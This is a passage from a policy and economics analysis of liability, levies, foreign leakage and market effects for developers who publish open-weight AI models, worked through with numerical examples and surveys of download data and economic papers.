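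Shavell concludes that a government should use both liability and a tax. Injurers should pay in full for any harm that leads to a successful lawsuit, and the tax should cover only the harm that lawsuits miss. He leaves out external benefits, but they are easy to subtract from the tax. Suppose victims could recover half of the harm caused by the model. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $30 million in damages if it took precautions and $50 million if it did not, so liability alone would make the precautions worthwhile. The levy could then be $30 million minus the external benefit, E, whether or not the developer took precautions. If E were $200 million, the government would pay the developer $170 million, and the developer would release the model with precautions and gain $160 million. If E were $10 million, the developer would owe a $20 million levy for releasing the model, so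 it would keep the model closed.

This works only if victims can recover at least a quarter of the harm. Otherwise, precautions save the developer less than $10 million in damages, and the levy has to provide the rest of the incentive. A start-up with $1 billion could pay only a sixth of the damage from the worm, so precautions would save it $6.7 million. A levy at least $3.3 million lower for careful releases would make up the difference. The assessor would still have to recognise the precautions, but could estimate their value much less exactly than if the levy had replaced lawsuits entirely.

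## Do releases move abroad when domestic developers are liable?

Liability and levies affect only the developers that a government can reach. If strict liability leads an American company to keep a model closed, people who would have downloaded it, including criminals, may use a Chinese model instead. Climate economists call this *leakage*. For liability, leakage is the share of the harm avoided at home that returns because releases or users move to suppliers outside the rule.

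A developer might relocate and publish the same model from another country. A foreign developer might fill the gap with a model it would not otherwise have published. Or users might switch to foreign models that are already available, in which case only the users need to respond to the law.

### When liability backfires

Suppose the external benefit, E, is $10 million and the developer could pay for any accident. Strict liability then prevents a careful release that would cost society $30 million, but a foreign model may take its place.

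Suppose a foreign developer responds by publishing a similar model without precautions that replaces 80% of the use. If harm and benefits are proportional to use, the foreign model causes $80 million of expected harm and brings outsiders $8 million of benefits. Society loses $72 million, not counting the foreign developer's profit. Strict liability has prevented $60 million of harm at home but led to $80 million from the foreign model, so leakage is 133%.

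| Value to society, $ million | E = 10 | E = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful domestic release | −30 | 160 |
| No release anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Careless foreign release replaces 80% | −72 | 80 |
| Careful foreign release replaces 80% | −40 | 112 |

With E at $10 million, liability backfires once a careless foreign model replaces more than a third of the domestic model's use. If the foreign model is as careful as the domestic one would have been, the threshold is 60%. Counting the foreign developer's profit also raises the threshold for a careless model, to one half. At 80% replacement, that profit would be $24 million, and counting it reduces the loss to $48 million.

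When E is $200 million, leakage cuts society's loss under strict liability from $160 million to $80 million, compared with a careful domestic release. The domestic developer still withholds a valuable model, but the foreign developer supplies most of the benefits.

The assumption that harm is proportional to use is too favourable to liability in the case of the worm, because a criminal needs only one copy of the model. If the foreign model attracted only 10% of the lawful users but could write the worm, it would bring $1 million of benefits and $100 million of expected harm.

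### When the foreign model would have existed anyway

The analysis so far covers the case where the foreign model exists only because liability stopped the domestic one. If foreign developers would have published their model anyway, the liability rule did not cause its harm, and the relevant effect is how the domestic release would have changed the foreign model's use.

| If the domestic model were published, it would attract | Value with domestic release ($ million) | Value without it ($ million) | Effect of strict liability ($ million) |
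|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the foreign model | −30 | −72 | −42 |
| Only new users | −102 | −72 | +30 |
| The lawful users but not the criminal | −50 | −72 | −22 |

The first row could describe accidents, such as bad medical advice, which become rarer when people switch to a safer model. In the second row, the two models serve different people, and strict liability works as well as it would without foreign competition. The last row fits the worm best. A criminal who can already download a model from a careless foreign developer has no reason to use one from a careful domestic developer, so stopping the domestic release prevents no harm. Society loses the domestic developer's $20 million gain and $2 million of benefits that the foreign model does not provide.

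Liability can prevent harm if the domestic model is more capable than foreign ones, because it might then help a criminal do something he could not do before. How much harm it prevents depends on how long that lead lasts. Suppose the worm is equally likely to appear in each of the ten years after release, and an equally capable foreign model arrives after one year whether or not the domestic model is released. Keeping the domestic model closed then prevents only the first year's $6 million of harm, which is less than the $20 million the developer would have gained from release. The lead would have to last more than three years for the harm prevented to exceed that gain.

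But this calculation may understate the value of a year's delay, because defenders who use the time well leave fewer targets for the foreign model when it arrives. Anthropic, for example, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release while selected organisations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

### How good are the substitutes?

Chinese open models are already more popular than American ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. China's share was about 56%, up from 29% a year earlier, and America's was 35%.

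Other counts give different shares. Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the past year. A Stanford analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found a much smaller gap between August 2024 and August 2025, with 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States. Companies' own figures are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. At the rate Lambert and Brand measured in February, Qwen would have had about 900 million downloads in six months, so Alibaba may be using a broader count.

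Downloads are also a poor guide to the models that matter most for catastrophic harm. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report. Automated systems may also download the same small model many times.

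Evidence about use and size also shows a Chinese lead. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by the leading open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model that Chinese developers published each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, so American developers often depend on the foreign supply.

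Chinese open models have led American ones in general performance since late 2024. Lambert and Brand base this on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and on a collection of standard tests. This lead is smaller than the gap in downloads. They suggest that a slightly better model can attract many more users because people tend to choose the best one available.

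Closed models remain ahead of the best open ones. The Cato Institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, cites a January 2026 study that found open models achieved more than 90% of closed models' performance. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its Kimi K3, released in July, trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models overall but beat two of their advanced models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. An average score of 90% is not a measure of whether a model can write a destructive worm. Jack Clark's prediction that Chinese open models would match Anthropic's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half is more relevant, but it is only a forecast.

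If an American developer withholds an ordinary open model, its users therefore still have good foreign alternatives for most lawful uses. The case for liability is stronger for a model that would be the first open one with the abilities of the best closed systems.

Foreign open models may gain such a model's abilities even if it stays closed. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with American models. Publishing the weights would make copying even easier, but the accusation suggests that some foreign open models depend on American closed ones.

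### Would foreign developers be careless?

The $72 million loss assumes that the foreign developer takes no precautions, which was not true of some recent Chinese releases. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights.

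People who already have the weights of older Chinese models can keep using them, however careful Chinese developers become. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Mindgard, another security company, spent a week breaking through the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons.

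The Chinese government may also limit future releases. In October, it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rule would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, and only four had passed the parameter threshold.

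If China refused export licences for its best models, there would be fewer foreign substitutes for the most dangerous American ones. But under the draft rules, open-source releases would receive licences automatically, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. A duty to register exports is already in force, but the licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

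### Has liability moved any releases?

No developer is known to have moved a release abroad because of liability. The rise of Chinese models is not evidence that any did, because they overtook American models in the summer of 2025, when no American law made developers strictly liable for publishing weights and the new European directive did not yet apply. Better performance, lower prices, generous licences and American companies' preference for closed models are more plausible explanations.

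Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards foreign and unsupervised systems, but his evidence concerns bans rather than liability. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of controlled AI chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations prohibited. These cases show that people evade bans on things they want, but not how a developer would respond to the prospect of paying damages.

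Research on environmental policy provides better estimates of how much activity moves abroad. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 25 studies, most of them based on economic models. For every 100 tons of emissions that a climate policy prevented at home, emissions elsewhere typically rose by 5 to 25 tons, and by 14 on average. When importers also had to pay for the emissions from producing their goods, the average fell to 6 tons.

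In the running example, leakage of 14% would undo $8.4 million of the $60 million in avoided harm. Even leakage of 25% would be well below the 56% at which strict liability backfires. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had led multinationals to shift emissions abroad between 2007 and 2014. But carbon prices were low for much of that time, and many exposed factories received free permits.

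Studies of *pollution havens*, countries that attract dirty industries with weak rules, find that some production does move abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, estimated that American air pollution rules led affected multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The closest parallel to a careless foreign developer replacing a domestic one comes from battery recycling. After the United States cut its limit for lead in the air by 90% in 2009, recycling moved to Mexico, which had a weaker limit. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that the health of babies born near Mexican recycling plants then worsened.

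These figures probably understate how readily users of open weights would switch to foreign models, because they can download one for free in an afternoon, while a builder has to pay for foreign cement and ship it.

Evidence from carbon pricing may overstate how readily developers would relocate. A carbon price applies to factories in the country that imposes it, so a company can avoid it by building its factory elsewhere. Liability usually depends on where the injury occurs, and an American victim might still be able to sue a developer that had moved to Singapore. If the developer kept $3 billion of assets in the United States, that would still exceed the $2 billion at which a strictly liable developer keeps its model closed. To escape liability, it would have to move its money and customers as well as its headquarters, and it would often be cheaper to publish anonymously or through a subsidiary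 with few assets.

Governments can also make it hard for AI companies to leave. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the October proposal, similar deals would need an export licence.

### Did the White House exempt Chinese models from testing?

In August 2026, several news reports suggested that the US government was treating Chinese open models more leniently than American companies' models. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, described a private meeting on 4 August at which officials told American companies that a new testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House had no immediate comment.

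The exemption reportedly covered American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026; Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The programme is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua adds that open models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact wording is unknown. An exemption from voluntary testing does not protect a developer from lawsuits.

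### Making somebody at home responsible

If victims cannot collect from a foreign developer, the law can give them someone closer to sue. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that imports a defective product into the EU is liable alongside the foreign manufacturer, as is any representative the manufacturer has authorised in the EU. If there is neither, liability can fall on the company that stores, packs or ships the product.

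This works well for a foreign toaster and for a foreign model inside a product that a European company sells. Suppose a medical software company would save $50,000 by using a carelessly developed foreign model, but the model would add $200,000 in expected patient injuries. If the company has to pay for those injuries, it will choose a safer model.

Importer liability works badly for weights that a foreign developer posts online, because there may be no importer. Hospitals and criminals that download the weights for their own use do not bring them to market. Since the directive also does not cover most of the worm's damage, importer liability would recover almost none of the $72 million loss in the running example.

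Liability for companies that host models or rent out computers would prevent more harm, because these companies can see who uses their services. Suppose $20 million of the foreign model's $80 million of expected harm comes from criminals using rented servers. If liable companies spent $3 million on screening and prevented $12 million of that harm, society's loss would fall from $72 million to $63 million. Most of the remaining harm would come from people who run the model on their own machines.

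Host liability matters more for the largest models. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even when heavily compressed, far more than a home computer has, so a criminal would probably have to rent equipment from a host. Criminals could still run smaller models on their own computers, and the host of a large model might be in a country that does not impose this liability.

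### Closing the market or making an agreement

A government could also keep foreign models out. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. It relied instead on bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic open models.

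A full ban would mostly affect lawful users. With E at $200 million, the careless foreign model is worth a net $80 million to society, which is $160 million of benefits minus $80 million of expected harm. A ban that stopped all the lawful users but not the criminal would eliminate the benefits and leave the expected harm. The criminal could also be in another country, writing a worm that spreads to American computers.

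Threatening a ban could be more useful than imposing one, provided officials make the threat before the developer publishes. If access to paying American customers is worth more than $10 million to a foreign developer, it would take the precautions rather than lose that access. With E at $10 million, taking them would reduce the loss from $72 million to $40 million. The threat would not influence a developer that sells nothing in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the related point that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

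An international agreement could address the cause of leakage by holding developers in every country to similar rules. But each government has a reason to stay out. Suppose a country would suffer 10% of the worldwide harm from its developer's model. A careless release earns the developer $30 million and does $10 million of harm to the country, while a careful release earns $20 million and does $6 million of harm to the country. Leaving aside the external benefit, the country is $6 million better off if its developer is careless.

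Oil shipping has a partial solution to this problem. Countries that joined the main treaty on spills require tankers to carry insurance before they enter port, even tankers registered in countries that did not join. Model weights do not have to pass through a port, where insurance could be checked. An agreement might still succeed on a narrow subject such as hacking, since China's draft would ban the export of some AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

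Agreements about future releases would leave existing models in circulation. Gomes therefore proposes putting controls in the chips that run models, overseen by an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. This is the only one of these proposals that might affect private individuals who download models, but he acknowledges that older chips without the controls would remain in use and that the monitoring would raise questions about civil liberties.

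## Does liability favour closed developers over open ones?

Liability can favour either closed or open developers, depending on the kind of harm, the rule and whether other free models remain available. When liability leads a developer to keep its weights private, companies that sell access to closed models lose a free competitor. But a company that runs its own service is easier to sue than one whose model runs on other people's computers.

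### What the same rule costs each developer

Suppose again that a careful open release would cause $80 million of expected harm and a closed release $20 million. If the closed service has 5,000 business customers, a strictly liable developer can cover its expected damages by charging each of them $4,000 more. The open developer would owe four times as much and couldn't pass any of it on to users, because it doesn't charge for the weights.

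A closed developer can also stop a harm that has already begun. Suppose a flaw in the model causes $2 million of harm a month. A closed developer that fixes it after one month owes $2 million. An open developer can publish a corrected version just as quickly, but if half the use continues on the old version, the developer owes another $1 million every month, for a total of $13 million in the first year.

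Closed developers can buy insurance more easily, because an insurer can check their records every year and demand changes to the service. They can also attract customers by offering them protection from lawsuits. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI software produced. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise encourages people to use the software and commits Microsoft to avoiding infringement.

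Open developers have two advantages of their own. Victims can trace less of the harm to them, and other companies usually deal with the model's users. The California cases against OpenAI concern a chatbot that OpenAI runs itself. If a clinic had built a chatbot from open weights, an injured patient would probably sue the clinic first.

These advantages matter most for small, scattered harms, such as a $300 fraud that nobody investigates. A $6 billion worm would justify a long investigation, so an open developer would be less likely to escape notice. Liability therefore probably favours open developers for minor harms and closed ones for disasters, provided the developer can pay.

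### Fewer open models and higher prices

Suppose ten developers could each publish a model like the one in the running example. Five have assets of $10 billion and five have $500 million.

| Rule | Richer developers | Smaller developers | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 5 careless releases | 5 careless releases | 10 |
| Negligence | 5 careful releases | 5 careless releases | 10 |
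| Strict liability | None | 5 careless releases | 5 |
| Strict liability with $6 billion of compulsory cover | None | None | 0 |

Strict liability alone halves the number of open models, but those that remain come from the developers least able to pay for an accident. Compulsory insurance removes those models too. This would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, since many publish weights to get noticed before they have customers.

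Entering the AI market is already difficult. The economist Anton Korinek finds economies of scale and scope in AI that may concentrate the market further. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that companies that enter early have large advantages, although they must keep spending on products and marketing to benefit from them.

With fewer open models, closed developers could charge more. Suppose 5,000 companies would each pay up to $50,000 a year for a closed model, and another 2,000 would pay up to $30,000. Serving each customer costs the developer $15,000 a year. A free open model costs $10,000 a year to run and is worth $15,000 less to each company than the closed one.

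While the open model is available, the closed developer can charge at most $25,000, and it makes a profit of $70 million by selling to all 7,000 companies. Without the open model, it raises its price to $50,000, keeps 5,000 customers and makes $175 million. Most of the extra profit is a transfer from customers to the developer. Society loses because 2,000 companies stop buying a service that each valued at $15,000 more than it cost to provide. That loss totals $30 million a year, and avoiding it is part of the open model's E.

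The effect on closed developers' safety spending is less clear. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells several competing firms access to its AI model. The provider chooses its safety spending, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms do further safety work before they compete for customers. If the firms could use an open-weight model instead, they would pay the provider less, but the provider would spend the same amount on safety.

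For example, suppose the provider's model is worth $100 million more to the firms than having no AI, and the provider receives half of that gain. A safety improvement worth another $8 million to the firms earns the provider $4 million. If an open model reduces the gain from $100 million to $40 million, the provider's income falls from $50 million to $20 million, but the improvement still earns it $4 million.

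Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and including them could change this result. A developer that an accident would put out of business has more to lose if its annual profit is $175 million instead of $70 million. A precaution that reduces the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save it an expected $1.75 million of a year's profit instead of $0.7 million. But customers with no alternative are less likely to leave after a smaller accident, so the developer would have less reason to prevent smaller accidents.

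### Laws that reward or require openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) studies a law that treats open models more favourably. A regulator first announces a threshold θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how open a model must be to qualify as open source, and a penalty p for developers that fall short. The developer of a general-purpose model then bargains over revenue with a specialist company that wants to adapt the model. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and finally the specialist decides how much to improve it.

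Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, but the developer gives up income. It meets the regulator's threshold only if

p > θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

The first term in the brackets is the developer's share, δ, of the revenue from the finished model, α₁. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with its initial performance, α₀. The developer subtracts its gain in reputation, εα₁, and the cost of running the model, cα₁, which users take over.

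Suppose that making a model fully open would lose the developer $50 million in revenue and cost $10 million to carry out, but bring in $15 million through a better reputation and save $5 million in running costs. Full openness would then cost the developer a net $40 million, so only a penalty above that amount would persuade it to open the model fully. If the penalty were $30 million, the developer would pay it and keep the model closed. If the regulator asked for only half as much openness, any penalty above $20 million would be enough.

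Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen penalty can make both the developer and the specialist better off when the original model is weak, because the specialist improves it much more once it is open. When the model is strong, the penalty can at most shift income from the developer to the specialist. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer withdraws its model from the market.

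This penalty falls on AI models that are *not* open enough, so it is almost the opposite of liability for publishing weights. It can represent the liability that the EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes on commercial developers but not on non-commercial open-source developers. But the size of that liability would depend on the harm caused, which the economic model does not include. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety.

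The penalty would represent liability for publishing only if it applied above the threshold. A developer could then avoid it by stopping just short of the threshold, for instance by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers without downloading it. Liability might hardly affect the strongest models, since Qiu and colleagues find that their developers generally prefer to keep them closed even without regulation. Liability would then mainly deter the release of weaker models. This prediction fits American companies better than Chinese ones, which have published much larger and more capable models.

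Developers must also consider whether openness will help a competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model in which an established developer sets its fee and its level of openness, and another company adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers. A newcomer then offers a rival AI model, and the company decides whether to switch. The developer's openness makes both AI models easier to adapt, while the company's experience helps only if it stays with the original.

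If experience matters little, the developer chooses full openness and a high fee, and accepts that it will lose the customer later. If experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it, which lets the developer be more open again. Fear of a competitor may therefore make a developer less open, whatever the liability rule.

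Xu and colleagues also find that requiring full openness can backfire. The developer can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. Suppose the requirement saves the customer $12 per use in adaptation costs, but the developer raises its fee from $10 to $30. The customer is $8 worse off and adapts the model less. Society loses if this damage exceeds the later benefit of easier switching.

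Liability for publishing would push developers towards less openness. Newcomers would then have less to build on, so liability could protect established companies even from rivals whose own models are closed.

### Who pays when one company builds on another's model

Open developers leave deployment to others, so a legislature might regulate only the companies that deploy their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could make products less safe. In the paper's economic model, the regulator sets minimum safety levels, and a developer and a specialist agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then makes the AI model safer at its own expense, and the specialist can improve it further. Customers pay more for a safer product.

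In the simplest case, each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of its own contribution. The table assumes the companies share the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
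| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When only the specialist has to meet a safety minimum, the developer stops contributing because it knows the specialist will make up the difference. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without regulation. Setting minimums for both companies raises safety and profits. Without them, each company spends too little on safety because the other collects half of the resulting revenue.

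This warning concerns weak standards, not liability. A specialist that pays damages saves money whenever it reduces the harm, whereas a minimum standard gives it no reason to exceed the minimum. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, but the victims of a computer worm may never have bought anything from either company. Even for standards, Tsoy does not find that regulation backfires, and he attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs, competition and bargaining.

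In Tsoy's main model, firms that use an AI system pay for its accidents, but an extension makes the provider liable too. If the law splits the same total liability differently, only the provider's fee changes. Suppose a software company expects to pay $1 million in damages, and a new law makes its AI provider pay $400,000 of that. The provider raises its fee by $400,000, and both companies earn the same profits and spend the same amounts on safety as before.

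That result holds only if the developer charges a fee. If the software company used free weights, the developer would have to bear the $400,000 itself, and might decide not to publish its next model. Moving liability to the developer can therefore stop an open release, even though it makes no difference to a closed developer. This is another reason to leave liability for ordinary failures with the companies that deploy open models, as long as they can pay.

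In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest in safety is proportional to the profit margin multiplied by the accident costs that safety work can reduce. New liability, as opposed to a different division of existing liability, has two effects. It lowers the margin by adding costs that nobody can prevent, and it raises the costs that safety work can reduce. Suppose the margin is $50 per customer and the reducible costs are $1. If liability adds $0.50 of reducible costs and $2 of unpreventable ones, the product rises from 50 to 48 × 1.5 = 72, so the companies invest more. If it adds $0.20 of reducible costs and $20 of unpreventable ones, the product falls to 30 × 1.2 = 36, so they invest less. Open weights may be closer to the second case if criminals can undo most of the safety work after downloading the model.

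De Chiara and colleagues present a model centred on liability. A developer decides how much to invest in the accuracy of its AI and sets a price. A professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to buy the AI, whether to check its recommendation and whether to take an action that might hurt a third party.

If the professional is liable, he makes the right decisions about checking and taking the risk. But he cannot see how much the developer invested, so the developer cannot charge more for better accuracy and invests nothing in it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional may become careless. Suppose a check costs $100 and prevents $250 of expected harm to a patient and $60 of damage to the doctor's reputation. A liable doctor would do the check, but one who risked only his reputation would skip it.

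De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only when checking is essential. As AI becomes more accurate, it may be better to make the developer liable. Open weights could weaken the case for shifting liability to the developer, because outsiders can test the published model and tell professionals how accurate it is. But a developer that charges nothing would still gain little from professionals' approval.

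The professional in this model can pay for the harm, whereas a criminal usually cannot. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who study products whose users injure other people. Making only the users liable works well if they can pay and can see how safe the product is. Otherwise, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the users cannot.

Under such a rule, a hospital would pay for its own mistakes with an open model, while the developer would owe almost all of the $6 billion if a penniless criminal wrote the worm. Suppose instead that users who could pay caused 70% of the expected harm. The developer would then expect to pay $18 million after a careful release and $30 million after a careless one. It would gain $2 million by publishing carefully and nothing by publishing carelessly, so it would publish carefully.

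### What the models leave out

| Model | Does the developer choose its openness? | Rule | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Yes | Penalty for too little openness | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Required openness, subsidies | None |
| Laufer and colleagues | No | Minimum safety levels | No separate victims |
| Tsoy | No | Minimum safety levels, liability for firms and, in an extension, the provider | Accident costs to companies; harm to consumers in an extension |
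| De Chiara and colleagues | No | Liability for the professional or the developer | Harm to third parties |

Some of these economic models let developers choose how open to be, and others make developers liable for harm, but none combines the decision to publish weights with liability for the harm others do with them. Their main results also leave out developers that go bankrupt and victims who cannot identify the AI model involved. The economic models help explain parts of the problem, but they cannot show how many open AI models a given liability rule would prevent.

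### What developers have supported

Closed developers might support liability if they expected it to eliminate free competitors. In the pricing example, eliminating them would raise the closed developer's profit by $105 million, far more than the $20 million it would expect to pay in damages. But if a foreign open model remained available, the developer could not raise its price and would lose the $20 million, which could lead it to oppose liability.

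Developers' positions on California's SB 1047 did not divide neatly between open and closed. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill in 2024, and so did OpenAI, whose best models were closed. Anthropic, another closed developer, said after the bill was amended in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI had published the weights of Grok-1 that March.

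In 2026 OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophes, which suggests that the company worries more about paying damages than about open competitors. The bill could also protect those competitors, so OpenAI's support is hard to explain as an attempt to drive them out. This support is still weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company may back a bill to influence later legislation or to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

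The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 is even less informative about liability, because it opposed prohibitions, and a company could sign it and still believe that developers should pay for the harm their models cause. According to Xu and colleagues, the signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers adapt models and avoid dependence on one supplier. Several signatories also had commercial reasons to sign, because they sell the chips or rent out the computers that run open models.

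Developers' release decisions also suggest motives other than liability. Meta published Llama weights through 2025 but introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed. Both companies faced the same unsettled American liability law, so the law alone is unlikely to explain why they moved in different directions.

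Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use data from Hugging Face to study why companies publish models. They find that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, developers recover the rest by learning from other people's work with a model, which helps them improve the next one and attract more users. But the estimate depends on their assumptions about costs, and they infer the long-term benefit partly from companies' choice to be open, so their estimate of it could also reflect other motives, such as weakening a competitor.

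If Jamison and Yu are right, liability may deter open releases more easily than the developer's $30 million gain suggests, because much of that gain is a forecast. Suppose $18 million of the gain depends on improvements to future models, and the developer halves that estimate. Its gain after paying for precautions then falls from $20 million to $11 million. Under negligence, it would now keep the model closed if it thought a court was more than 18% likely to wrongly find it careless after an accident, compared with 33% before.
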